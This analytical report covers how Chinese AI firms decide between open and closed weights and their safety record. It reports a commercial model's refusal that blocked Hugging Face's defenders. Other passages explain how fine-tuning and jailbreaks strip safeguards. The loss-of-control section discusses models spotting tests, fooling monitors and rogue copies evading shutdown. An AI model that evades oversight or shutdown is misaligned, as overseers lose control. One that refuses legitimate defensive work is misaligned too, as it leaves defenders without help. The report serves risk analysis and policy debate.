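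By then Alibaba was also looking for ways to make money from models that ran on other people's machines. In August it planned to take a share of revenue from large commercial users of its next open Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had already included such a term in its Kimi K3 licence. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can claim up to 30%. Alibaba had not settled its own percentage.

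#### The closing of Qwen4-Max

On 16 November 2026, 40 days after Tsai's talk, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's own services. Alibaba promised to release smaller models in the series soon (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*).

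Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba promised in August to release, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. Its policy on top models has gone back and forth, and in November 2026 it returned to its earlier practice of keeping them closed.

A European company that took Tsai's advice could keep using any Qwen model it had downloaded, but to use Qwen4-Max it would have to rely on a Chinese supplier that could cut it off, which is the dependence he had warned against.

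Neither Tsai nor Wu said in the talk or the earnings call why Qwen4-Max's weights were closed. In his prepared remarks on 19 November, Wu praised the model's size and abilities without mentioning that decision. Answering a question that day, he said that an app without a distinctive and stronger model of its own may struggle to keep its users, and that if many apps run on the same model, any of them is easy to replace (每经网). Alibaba sells such apps, so by this reasoning it should not give its best model to competing app makers. But Wu was discussing whether apps or models matter more, not explaining the decision on Qwen4-Max.

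Liang's arithmetic suggests another motive. If he is right, DeepSeek can leave its model open because other hosts can't run it as cheaply. But if rival cloud companies can run Qwen at roughly Alibaba's cost, they can undercut almost any markup. Alibaba could solve that problem with a licence that takes a share of their revenue, which it planned in August, or by withholding the weights, which it did in November.

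Alibaba did not raise its list price when it closed the model's weights. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost overseas in August.

### Yan Junjie, Zhang Peng and Kai-Fu Lee

In January 2025, when MiniMax first released the weights of a large language model, Yan told the Chinese outlet LatePost that openness speeds up technical progress and that, if he could choose again, he would have open-sourced from the first day. He also favoured openness because he wanted MiniMax to be known for its technology.

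MiniMax was a small firm competing with Alibaba and ByteDance for engineers and attention, so being known for its technology had commercial value. It also had other products to sell, and most of its revenue came from consumer apps, including a chat app with invented characters and a video generator called Hailuo. MiniMax opened its text models but kept its leading video models closed. That makes sense if openness was a way to win attention for text models that few people would otherwise have paid for, but if Yan thought openness was right in itself, he would need a reason to keep the video models closed.

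Zhang Peng gives no argument for open weights in the statements discussed so far, so Zhipu's releases are better evidence than his words. In March 2023, Zhipu released a small chatbot model that many Chinese developers adopted. It kept its flagship GLM-4 closed in January 2024, but released the weights of its flagship GLM-4.5 in July 2025, six months after R1. Liang's word "forced" plausibly describes that last step.

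Open weights could help Zhipu's business too. Before it listed its shares, Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on the premises of companies and public bodies. These clients can try the free version first, then pay Zhipu to adapt it, connect it to internal systems and keep it running.

Kai-Fu Lee's stance on open weights changed with his company's commercial position. 01.AI released Yi-34B openly in November 2023, when it was a newcomer and needed attention. In May 2024 it kept its stronger model, Yi-Large, closed but continued to release smaller ones openly. In March 2025 Lee told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had shown that open source had won. By then 01.AI was adapting DeepSeek's models for clients.

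Lee was probably right that free models of that quality would put pressure on companies such as OpenAI. But 01.AI had also come to use other companies' models. Good open models now save it the cost of training its own, and a licence term like Moonshot's could one day raise its costs. We would therefore expect someone in his business to praise openness, as he did in 2025, whatever he believes.

### Who closed their best models in 2026?

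| Firm | Recent top model | Are the weights available? | Leader's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 (launched November 2025) | Closed at launch | None found |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed; smaller versions promised | None found |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Subscription only at launch; GLM-5 was open in February | None found |
| DeepSeek | Its V-series models | Open | Liang says DeepSeek runs the same model it releases |
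| MiniMax | A new model (August 2026) | Open release planned | None found for this model |
| 01.AI | None of its own | Adapts other firms' models | Lee says it could not afford to compete |

"None found" means that an executive may still have answered the question at an event that no one reported. The MiniMax entry is based on an announcement reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times story that doesn't quote Yan. Baidu later released a preview of a lighter model, Ernie 5.5 Flash, on 12 November 2026, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (Global Times, 2026).

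Alibaba's silence is the most striking, because its chairman had just told Europeans how much openness mattered. Liu Dayiheng, who heads Qwen, had also defended openness at Wuzhen on 3 November. He said it prevents price monopolies, lets users protect their data by running models locally, and lets outsiders add the minority languages and specialised uses that big companies neglect. All of these arguments apply to Qwen4-Max. Liu acknowledged that open models carry risks, but Alibaba did not cite danger as its reason for closing that model.

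### Conviction, catching up or selling services?

A leader who believes in openness, one who is trying to catch up and one who wants to sell cloud services may all say the same things while their companies are behind. Their actions should start to differ once their companies take the lead or have outside shareholders to satisfy.

| Motive | If the firm takes the lead | If it lists its shares |
|---|---|---|
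| Conviction | It still releases its best model | It still does, and accepts the cost |
| Catching up | It closes its best model | No change unless its rank has changed |
| Selling cloud or services | It closes, or charges for, whatever rivals could resell | It comes under more pressure to do so |

A company that is behind has a reason to release open weights, because few customers will pay for the second-best closed model. If it gives the model away, developers try it, outsiders build tools for it, and the market leader finds it harder to charge high prices. But once the company takes the lead, it has customers who would pay, and giving the model away helps its competitors catch up.

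This fits what Baidu said in 2024 and 2025 very well, and it fits 01.AI's decision to close Yi-Large. It fits less well with Baidu's decision to keep its flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed. Li told TIME that Baidu probably couldn't match what Google and OpenAI invest, so if Baidu opened its models only to catch up, it should have opened Ernie 5.0 too. Baidu sells access to its models through its cloud, which better explains why it kept the flagship closed while releasing others.

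Alibaba also fits the sales explanation better. It kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it had not taken a clear lead. Stan notes that on one coding test in Alibaba's own charts, the model scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but on another it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Because Alibaba was behind a domestic rival on a major test, it still had reason to court developers with free weights. It chose instead to sell the large model and promise free weights for the smaller ones, which can attract customers to the paid model.

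A stock market listing does not seem to determine whether a company releases its models openly. Baidu and Alibaba were public companies both when they opened models and when they closed them. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, yet Zhipu released GLM-5 openly the following month and MiniMax was planning another open release in August. Zhipu's decision on whether to release the weights of GLM-5.4 will be a further test, since the company now has investors to satisfy and a subscription business to protect.

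DeepSeek is the best case for conviction as the reason for open weights, but nobody has fully tested that conviction. Liang promised openness in 2024, when DeepSeek was little known, and kept to it after R1 made the company famous. DeepSeek then released DeepInfer after it had taken outside money. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) gives the valuation as about $52 billion. The new investors can't easily overrule Liang, because he owns more than four-fifths of the operating company. One investor who took part in the talks told 刘 (*梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, 2026) that his firm didn't invest, partly because it couldn't see a clear way to get its money back.

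DeepSeek has never had to decide whether to give away a model that was better than everyone else's. By Liang's account, it trails the American companies because it is short of chips. He told investors that its strongest models would stay open because he saw no benefit in closing them, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), though 刘 describes this only as very likely. If DeepSeek did build the best model, customers might pay a hundred times what it cost to run, and by Liang's arithmetic, closing it would then bring a large benefit.

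## What do they say about the dangers of releasing weights?

Alibaba gave no safety reason for closing Qwen4-Max, but three months earlier Zhipu had withheld a model's weights and publicly cited danger as the reason. In November 2026, Zhipu published a framework for releasing such models, written with the safety organisation Concordia AI. DeepSeek has published tests showing that its R1 model is considerably safer on DeepSeek's own servers than on anyone else's. Neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek has said which test result would make it withhold a model's weights permanently.

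### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a closed model sees every request. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, but that nobody can do this for a downloaded model. If a developer discovers a danger after releasing an open model, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Releasing weights can't be undone, so a company that waits loses time but can still choose whether to release them.

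The safeguards are also easy to remove. Models mostly learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, and further training (fine-tuning) can make them forget. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the Zhipu and Concordia AI framework, say that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards, so a business that adapts a model for its customers may weaken them by accident.

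Developers therefore have to decide correctly whether to release a model, using tests that may be wrong. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that an open model that passes a poorly set safety threshold spreads worldwide, and criminals anywhere can adapt it.

Supporters of open weights reply that the people protecting computer systems need good models too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, was fighting off an attacker when a commercial model refused to help. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

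Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, which refused none of the cyber or biology tasks it was given.

Hugging Face's experience supports a fair criticism of closed models, which is that their filters can block the wrong people. A provider can fix that by checking who its customers are and giving defenders fuller access, but nobody can restrict an attacker's copy of an open model.

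### What the framework asks of developers

The framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. It begins with the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny, cheaper research and less concentration of power. It then adapts the six stages of an existing framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which assumed that developers control their models after launch.

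| Stage | What the developer does | What changes with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Lists the ways the model could cause harm | The developer can't see misuse, and flaws spread into products built on the model |
| Risk thresholds | Uses yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (unacceptable outcomes) | The warnings should come sooner |
| Risk analysis | Tests the model throughout its life | The tests should cover what an attacker could turn it into |
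| Risk evaluation | Puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Checks on users no longer work once the weights are out |
| Risk mitigation | Reduces the risk | Most of the work has to come before release |
| Risk governance | Decides who is responsible for what | Websites that host models and firms that adapt them need their own rules |

Under the framework, a developer may release the weights of a green-zone model in full. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only response the framework provides is action by others, such as the websites that host the model.

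#### Why the warnings should come sooner

Tse and colleagues set thresholds by weighing four factors together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model. A closed model runs under its provider's rules, while an open one may run in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's flat.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause the harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. An open release reaches all of them at once.
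- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do. For a closed model, this means the product with its safeguards working. For an open one, it means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, which depends on such things as its cybersecurity and its controls on mail-order DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. Under the framework, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one because it has more possible users and weaker controls. Ordinary criminals lack the skill to remove the safeguards, but one professional team can remove them and upload the result for everyone else.

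Resilience is the weakest part of this framework. Under the framework, the same model may be acceptable or not depending on the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open release reaches many societies. On the day of its release, a model that Singapore could cope with will also reach countries whose hospitals run ten-year-old software. A cautious developer would have to set its threshold for the least prepared country, but the framework does not include this requirement.

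#### What to do before and after release

The framework describes filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the most promising safeguard, because a user can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Models trained this way resist tampering much better than models patched after training. But filtering doesn't stop someone from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it, and researchers don't yet know exactly which data produces which ability.

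Methods for making a trained model forget what it knows have a poor record. Attackers have defeated leading ones by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Separate programs that screen questions and answers are even easier to defeat, because anyone with the weights can switch them off. They still prevent accidents and deter amateurs.

Before releasing a model's weights, the developer should fine-tune the model for harm and measure what it can then do. The developer should give auditors full access to the weights and compare the results with tools that criminals already have. It should repeat the relevant tests after any substantial change to the model.

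The developer can embed a hidden mark in the weights to help trace altered copies after release. It can also watch for abuse on its own hosted version, as a clue to what people do with the model elsewhere, and share reports of incidents. Websites that distribute models can check who downloads them. The framework admits that people can remove the marks and that monitoring remains underdeveloped. It also leaves open who is responsible when someone else alters a model and causes harm.

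### One hacking model, closed and open

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives misuse thresholds from expected harm, taking into account how a company releases its model. A simplified calculation of this kind, with invented numbers, makes the framework's reasoning easier to follow.

Suppose a new model is good at breaking into company networks, and 1,000 criminals a year would like to use it. The developer decides that society can absorb 50 extra successful attacks a year. For now, assume the criminals have no other tool as good.

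| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who get to use it | 100, because the provider blocks 900 | 400, because the rest lack the machines or skill |
| Share who succeed | 20%, with safeguards working | 50%, with safeguards removed |
| Extra attacks a year | 20 | 200 |
| Limit | 50 | 50 |

The developer can sell access to the closed model, but releasing the same model openly causes four times as many attacks as the limit allows. The success rate at which the model reaches the limit also depends on how it is released. The closed model has 100 criminal users and reaches the limit when half of them succeed, while the open model has 400 and reaches it when 12.5% do.

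If the developer gives security teams early access to the model and they fix enough flaws to stop three quarters of the attacks, 50 remain and the open model just meets the limit. A closed provider can give security teams early access too, so this benefit comes from sharing the model with defenders and not necessarily from publishing its weights.

The answer also changes if a similar model is already free to download. If 160 of the 200 attacks would have happened anyway, the new release adds only 40 and falls within the limit. The framework accepts this argument, known as marginal risk, but warns that small increases add up. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 40 attacks, all five stay within the limit, but together they add 200 attacks a year.

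The result depends heavily on how many criminals can run the model and how many attacks would have happened anyway. A developer can't observe either number after releasing the weights, which is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error.

### Does the framework bind Zhipu?

The framework makes recommendations to developers but doesn't commit Zhipu to following them. It doesn't name any GLM model that must pass its tests or anyone at Zhipu who could stop a release. It takes its red lines from the earlier framework and doesn't set any for Zhipu.

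Critics can still cite Zhipu's endorsement of the view that open models need stricter thresholds than closed ones. Zhipu would look foolish if it argued the opposite about its next release.

The framework's one example from Zhipu's own practice is GLM-5.3, which the company announced in August 2026. Zhipu trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. By the company's figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored below both on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

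Zhipu first gave the model to selected security partners and withheld the weights. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, adding that such a world also needed "an open shield." Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. His claim is modest, but he is not fully independent, because Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Zhipu.

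The delay lasted two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Once Zhipu published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, not only Zhipu's chosen partners.

Two weeks could still do some good. Zhipu published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use. But volunteers maintain many such projects, and a fix protects only those who install it, so few organisations could have obtained and installed all the fixes in two weeks.

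Under the framework, a model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while a model level with it needs only standard tests and shared guidance. GLM-5.3 was hard to classify because it was ahead of the frontier on one hacking test and behind on the other. The framework praises the staged release but does not say which group the model belonged to, or what findings by the partners would have kept the weights private.

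Anthropic argued in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, largely because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when customers distrust open ones. But a month later, Zhipu endorsed a framework that also lists the ability to download and modify a model as reasons for caution.

### Why loss of control is missing

The framework lists misuse and accidents among the risks that open release makes worse, but deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release increases this danger compared with closed release. It says loss of control will be added if such evidence appears. But it keeps the earlier framework's red line for loss of control, so a developer following it would still suspend the release of a model that crossed that line.

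This has some merit. If a model tends to deceive its users, it will do so whether or not they can download it. Open weights also let outside researchers look inside the model for signs of deception, which could make loss of control less likely. And a short document about open release doesn't need to cover every danger of AI.

But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because open release makes evidence hard to collect. The framework says developers can't see how people use downloaded models. If an altered copy acted against its user's wishes on a private server, the developer would probably never hear of it.

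On loss of control, the framework also says that fine-tuning can accidentally erode safeguards, and that a flaw in a popular model, such as an ability to fool monitoring, can spread to everything built on it. It adds that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. This is worse for an open model, because testing can't stop it once it has been released.

Open release also makes it easier for a rogue model to run outside its developer's control. A closed model would first have to steal its own weights, and the developer might notice or shut it down before it succeeded. An open model's weights are already on thousands of machines, so a rogue copy would need only computing power, and nobody could shut down all the copies at once.

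This shows how open release could make loss of control more likely, though it doesn't prove that it has so far. Anyone whose framework assumes a release can't be reversed should not wait for proof, because by then it would be impossible to withdraw the models that provided it.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba have published

DeepSeek's most detailed public account of safety came with its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The paper acknowledges that people can "jailbreak" R1, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, to get dangerous content such as plans for making explosives. It adds that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that others can fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. Tse and colleagues cite R1 as an example of this.

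DeepSeek's researchers ran R1 through public safety tests and 1,120 questions of their own, and compared it with other companies' models. They rated its safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it much higher when they added DeepSeek's risk control system, which checks a conversation for suspicious words and has another model judge whether the conversation is safe.

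The system runs on DeepSeek's servers and does not come with the weights. Someone who downloads R1 gets the moderately safe version unless they build a similar system. The paper advises businesses to build one, but someone using R1 for crime would not follow that advice.

The paper discloses a weakness that many companies would rather not publicise. But its questions mostly test whether the model gives harmful answers on subjects such as discrimination and crime, so they reveal little about whether it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. They also test the model as DeepSeek trained it, whereas OpenAI, before releasing open models in August 2025, fine-tuned one for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI's approach is closer to what the new framework recommends. DeepSeek has reportedly also tested for some severe risks, but it has not published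 the results.

In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that check questions and answers for harmful content, sometimes while the main model is still writing. These help honest businesses that run Qwen on their own machines, but an attacker running Qwen can leave them out.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax welcomed the spread of powerful models in his 2025 keynote. Releasing weights helps spread them, but it also makes them available to people whom no company would accept as customers.

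### What Concordia AI's monitoring has found

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it scores a model's capability and safety on published tests and combines the two scores into a risk index. A model that does well on tests of pathogen knowledge and seldom refuses harmful requests gets a high index for biological risk.

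The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the previous year, the highest recorded index rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, although the summary reports no such fall for loss of control. xAI's models showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, so the pattern was not simply a difference between Chinese and American models.

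Almost all the models had weak safeguards. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. When Concordia AI tried 31 ways of jailbreaking the models, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter *AI Safety in China* then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A year earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had found no model past its yellow line for hacking. The two projects may use different thresholds, and the new version of the platform may have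 changed the scores, so these results don't show exactly how fast the risk rose. They are consistent with what Zhipu reported about GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

The 2025 report also found that open and closed models were generally about equal in capability and safety, although the most capable were mostly closed. A refusal counts towards a model's safety score even if users can train the model to stop refusing, so equal scores don't show that releasing weights adds little danger. By the reasoning of Concordia AI's own framework with Zhipu, an open model is less safe than a closed one with the same scores, because the open model's safety score can fall to almost nothing after somebody downloads it.

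## What have they said about working with Western labs?

The heads of the six companies have talked about Western firms mainly as suppliers, customers and rivals. Their record on joint safety work is shorter and consists largely of signing documents that other people drafted. Zhipu wrote its framework for open models with a Chinese safety organisation, and no Western lab was a co-author.

### Four kinds of cooperation

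"Cooperation" can mean at least four things. Companies can share research, for example by publishing how they trained a model. They can buy and sell, as when a phone maker pays for a chatbot. They can agree on safety standards, such as the tests a model must pass before release. Or they can coordinate the pace of development, so that nobody trains a more powerful system until everyone has met certain conditions.

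A leader can support one kind of cooperation and reject another. Sales bring in money and published research attracts engineers, but a safety standard may delay a product, and an agreement on the pace of development could cause a company to lose its place in the market. A speech praising openness or collaboration is therefore weak evidence that the speaker would accept a shared safety test.

In a 2024 interview with 暗涌, Liang Wenfeng said Chinese companies had grown used to building on other people's inventions and should start contributing their own. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

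Joe Tsai has complained about the same chip ban. On a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund in April 2024, he said that China was perhaps two years behind the leading American developers and that the chip controls had affected Alibaba's cloud business. He expected China to make its own high-end chips eventually. In February 2025 he confirmed in Dubai that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. He has also complained, in Turin, that America's closed labs had stopped publishing research papers.

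Kai-Fu Lee has written more about the rivalry itself. *AI Superpowers* predicted that China would match or overtake the United States in applying AI, but it rejected the comparison with an arms race because both countries could gain from the technology. In March 2025 he told Reuters that Chinese developers had been six to nine months behind and were now about three months behind in some core technologies. He called the chip sanctions a "double-edged sword" because they had also forced Chinese firms to become more inventive. His view of the rivalry is friendlier than that of most politicians in either country, but it doesn't include a proposal for how their labs should work together.

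| Kind of cooperation | Leaders' statements and signatures | What their companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing research | Liang wants Chinese firms to contribute original work; Tsai criticises American labs for not publishing | DeepSeek put its R1 paper through peer review |
| Buying and selling | Liang, Tsai and Lee on chip controls; Tsai on Apple; Robin Li welcomed a 2025 deal to put Baidu's robotaxis on Uber | Alibaba added Nvidia's robotics software to its cloud; Zhipu appealed for processors |
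| Safety standards | Tang Jie signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments |
| Pace of development | Zhang Peng signed the call to prohibit superintelligence | The Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own limits |

Robin Li's "Manhattan Project" remark doesn't fit in any row because he was describing how Americans see the race. Yan Junjie's hope that AGI will belong to many companies doesn't fit either, because it is a prediction about competition.

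Zhipu's appeal for chips shows how trade and politics overlap. On 21 February 2026, after demand for its GLM-5 model exceeded its computing power, the company asked Chinese and global chip suppliers for help, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. American suppliers needed an export licence to sell to Zhipu because it had been on the US entity list for 13 months. By the end of March, Zhang Peng was instead saying that Zhipu was speeding up its use of Chinese chips, Reuters reports in *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026).

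### The AGI-Next summit

Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong. Tang Jie convened it, and the speakers included Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI; Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen; and Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript.

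The panel's moderator, the investor Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called it "a dangerous question" and, when pressed for a number, said 20%, which he considered very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was quite high, but neither Yao nor Tang gave a figure.

Yao's answer came with three conditions. China would have to solve its chip shortage, above all by mastering lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. It would also need business customers who pay well for software, and more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Earlier in the panel, he had named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next big change in method. The two answers are consistent if Chinese companies win by improving on what others invent, which he described as their strength so far.

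Lin attributed his low number to China's shortage of computing power. He said the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and that American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while serving existing customers used up most of Qwen's. Using a smaller share for research widens the gap. If an American lab had ten times the computing power of a Chinese lab and used half of it for research, while the Chinese lab used a tenth, the American lab would have 50 times as much for research. Lin did see a possible advantage in the shortage, because a team with few chips has to design its models and hardware to work well together.

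Tang was just as blunt in his own talk. He said some people were excited that Chinese models seemed to have passed American ones, but the gap "might still be widening". Most American models are closed, so a Chinese company that leads the rankings of open models has beaten few of its main rivals. His comment about the gap is more believable because it was awkward for the founder of a newly listed company to make that week.

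The speakers talked a lot about risk, but they meant the risk of wasting a career or an investment. Yao said Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", meaning problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. Training a large model on text is hard, but everyone knows it works. Nobody yet knows how to give a model long-term memory, so fewer people try. Lin admired the Americans who kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. Tang thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming bolder and wanted the government to give them more time for real innovation.

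#### Did safety cooperation come up?

Nobody in the translated half of the transcript proposes working with an American lab on safety. The untranslated half may include such a proposal, and a summit about the next technical breakthrough was not an obvious place to make one.

Safety did come up at the end, when Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, said people want AI to take on harder tasks but fear that it will surpass them. He told the companies that they might not need to think as far ahead as conscious machines, but did have to consider alignment and governance. He also questioned the usual aim of alignment, saying that humans are greedy and deceptive, so they are hardly the highest standard for a machine to copy. He thought governing the people who build and use AI mattered most. He listed duties for entrepreneurs that would apply to a company in any country, but didn't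 discuss what companies in different countries owe one another.

Moonshot's Yang Zhilin came closest to addressing the pace of AI development, and he opposed slowing down. Quoting a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's model, he said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Moonshot is not one of the six companies, but it competes directly with most of them.

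Research exchange was already happening without anyone proposing it. Lin had just returned from the San Francisco Bay Area and mentioned talking to people at Google DeepMind. Yao had brought his experience from OpenAI to Tencent. He recommended that Chinese people learn to use products like Claude and ChatGPT, though he noted that Claude might not be available to them.

### How the companies answered accusations of copying

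American accusations of distillation make any kind of cooperation harder for four of the six companies. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but American labs object when a competitor does it to theirs without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese lab can't become an ordinary customer and negotiate terms.

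In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) puts the number of accounts at about 25,000. That averages roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a campaign like this would be hard to detect by checking accounts individually.

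On 8 September three US security agencies made the accusation official and extended it to Zhipu and another start-up, StepFun. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said DeepSeek had used the method to make training data for R1, which would undermine its claim to have built the model cheaply. Baidu and 01.AI were not among the companies accused.

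| Company | Its answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | In September 2025, said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models; no immediate reply in September 2026 |
| Alibaba | No reply to the *Global Times* by its deadline in June 2026; no immediate reply in September |
| MiniMax | No immediate reply in September 2026 |
| Zhipu | No immediate reply in September 2026 |

The September 2026 entries come from Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026), and any of the four may have answered later. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba was silent in June. It was written for a state newspaper that was defending Alibaba, so the company could have expected sympathetic coverage.

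DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples. It acknowledged that the model underneath R1 had learned from the web, including any AI-written text already there. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two outside researchers who found the denial plausible. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, had reviewed the paper. He couldn't be completely sure, but other labs had repeated DeepSeek's method well enough to suggest that it didn't need OpenAI's examples. The denial covers only R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't address Anthropic's claim about Claude, which came five months later.

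Alibaba responded by barring its staff from using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. An insider confirmed the ban nine days after Reuters reported Anthropic's letter. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) says the company cited security, because Anthropic had acknowledged hiding code in its software to track certain users. The ban suggests that some employees had been using the tools, but it does not prove that Alibaba trained Qwen on them.

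The Chinese government has said far more than the companies have. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also said that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). Both statements can be true only if the ministry means different things by "distillation" in each. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the government rejected the September accusations within a day as groundless and without legal basis. Moonshot also responded, crediting Kimi K3's performance to original improvements in the model's architecture, according to DW (2026).

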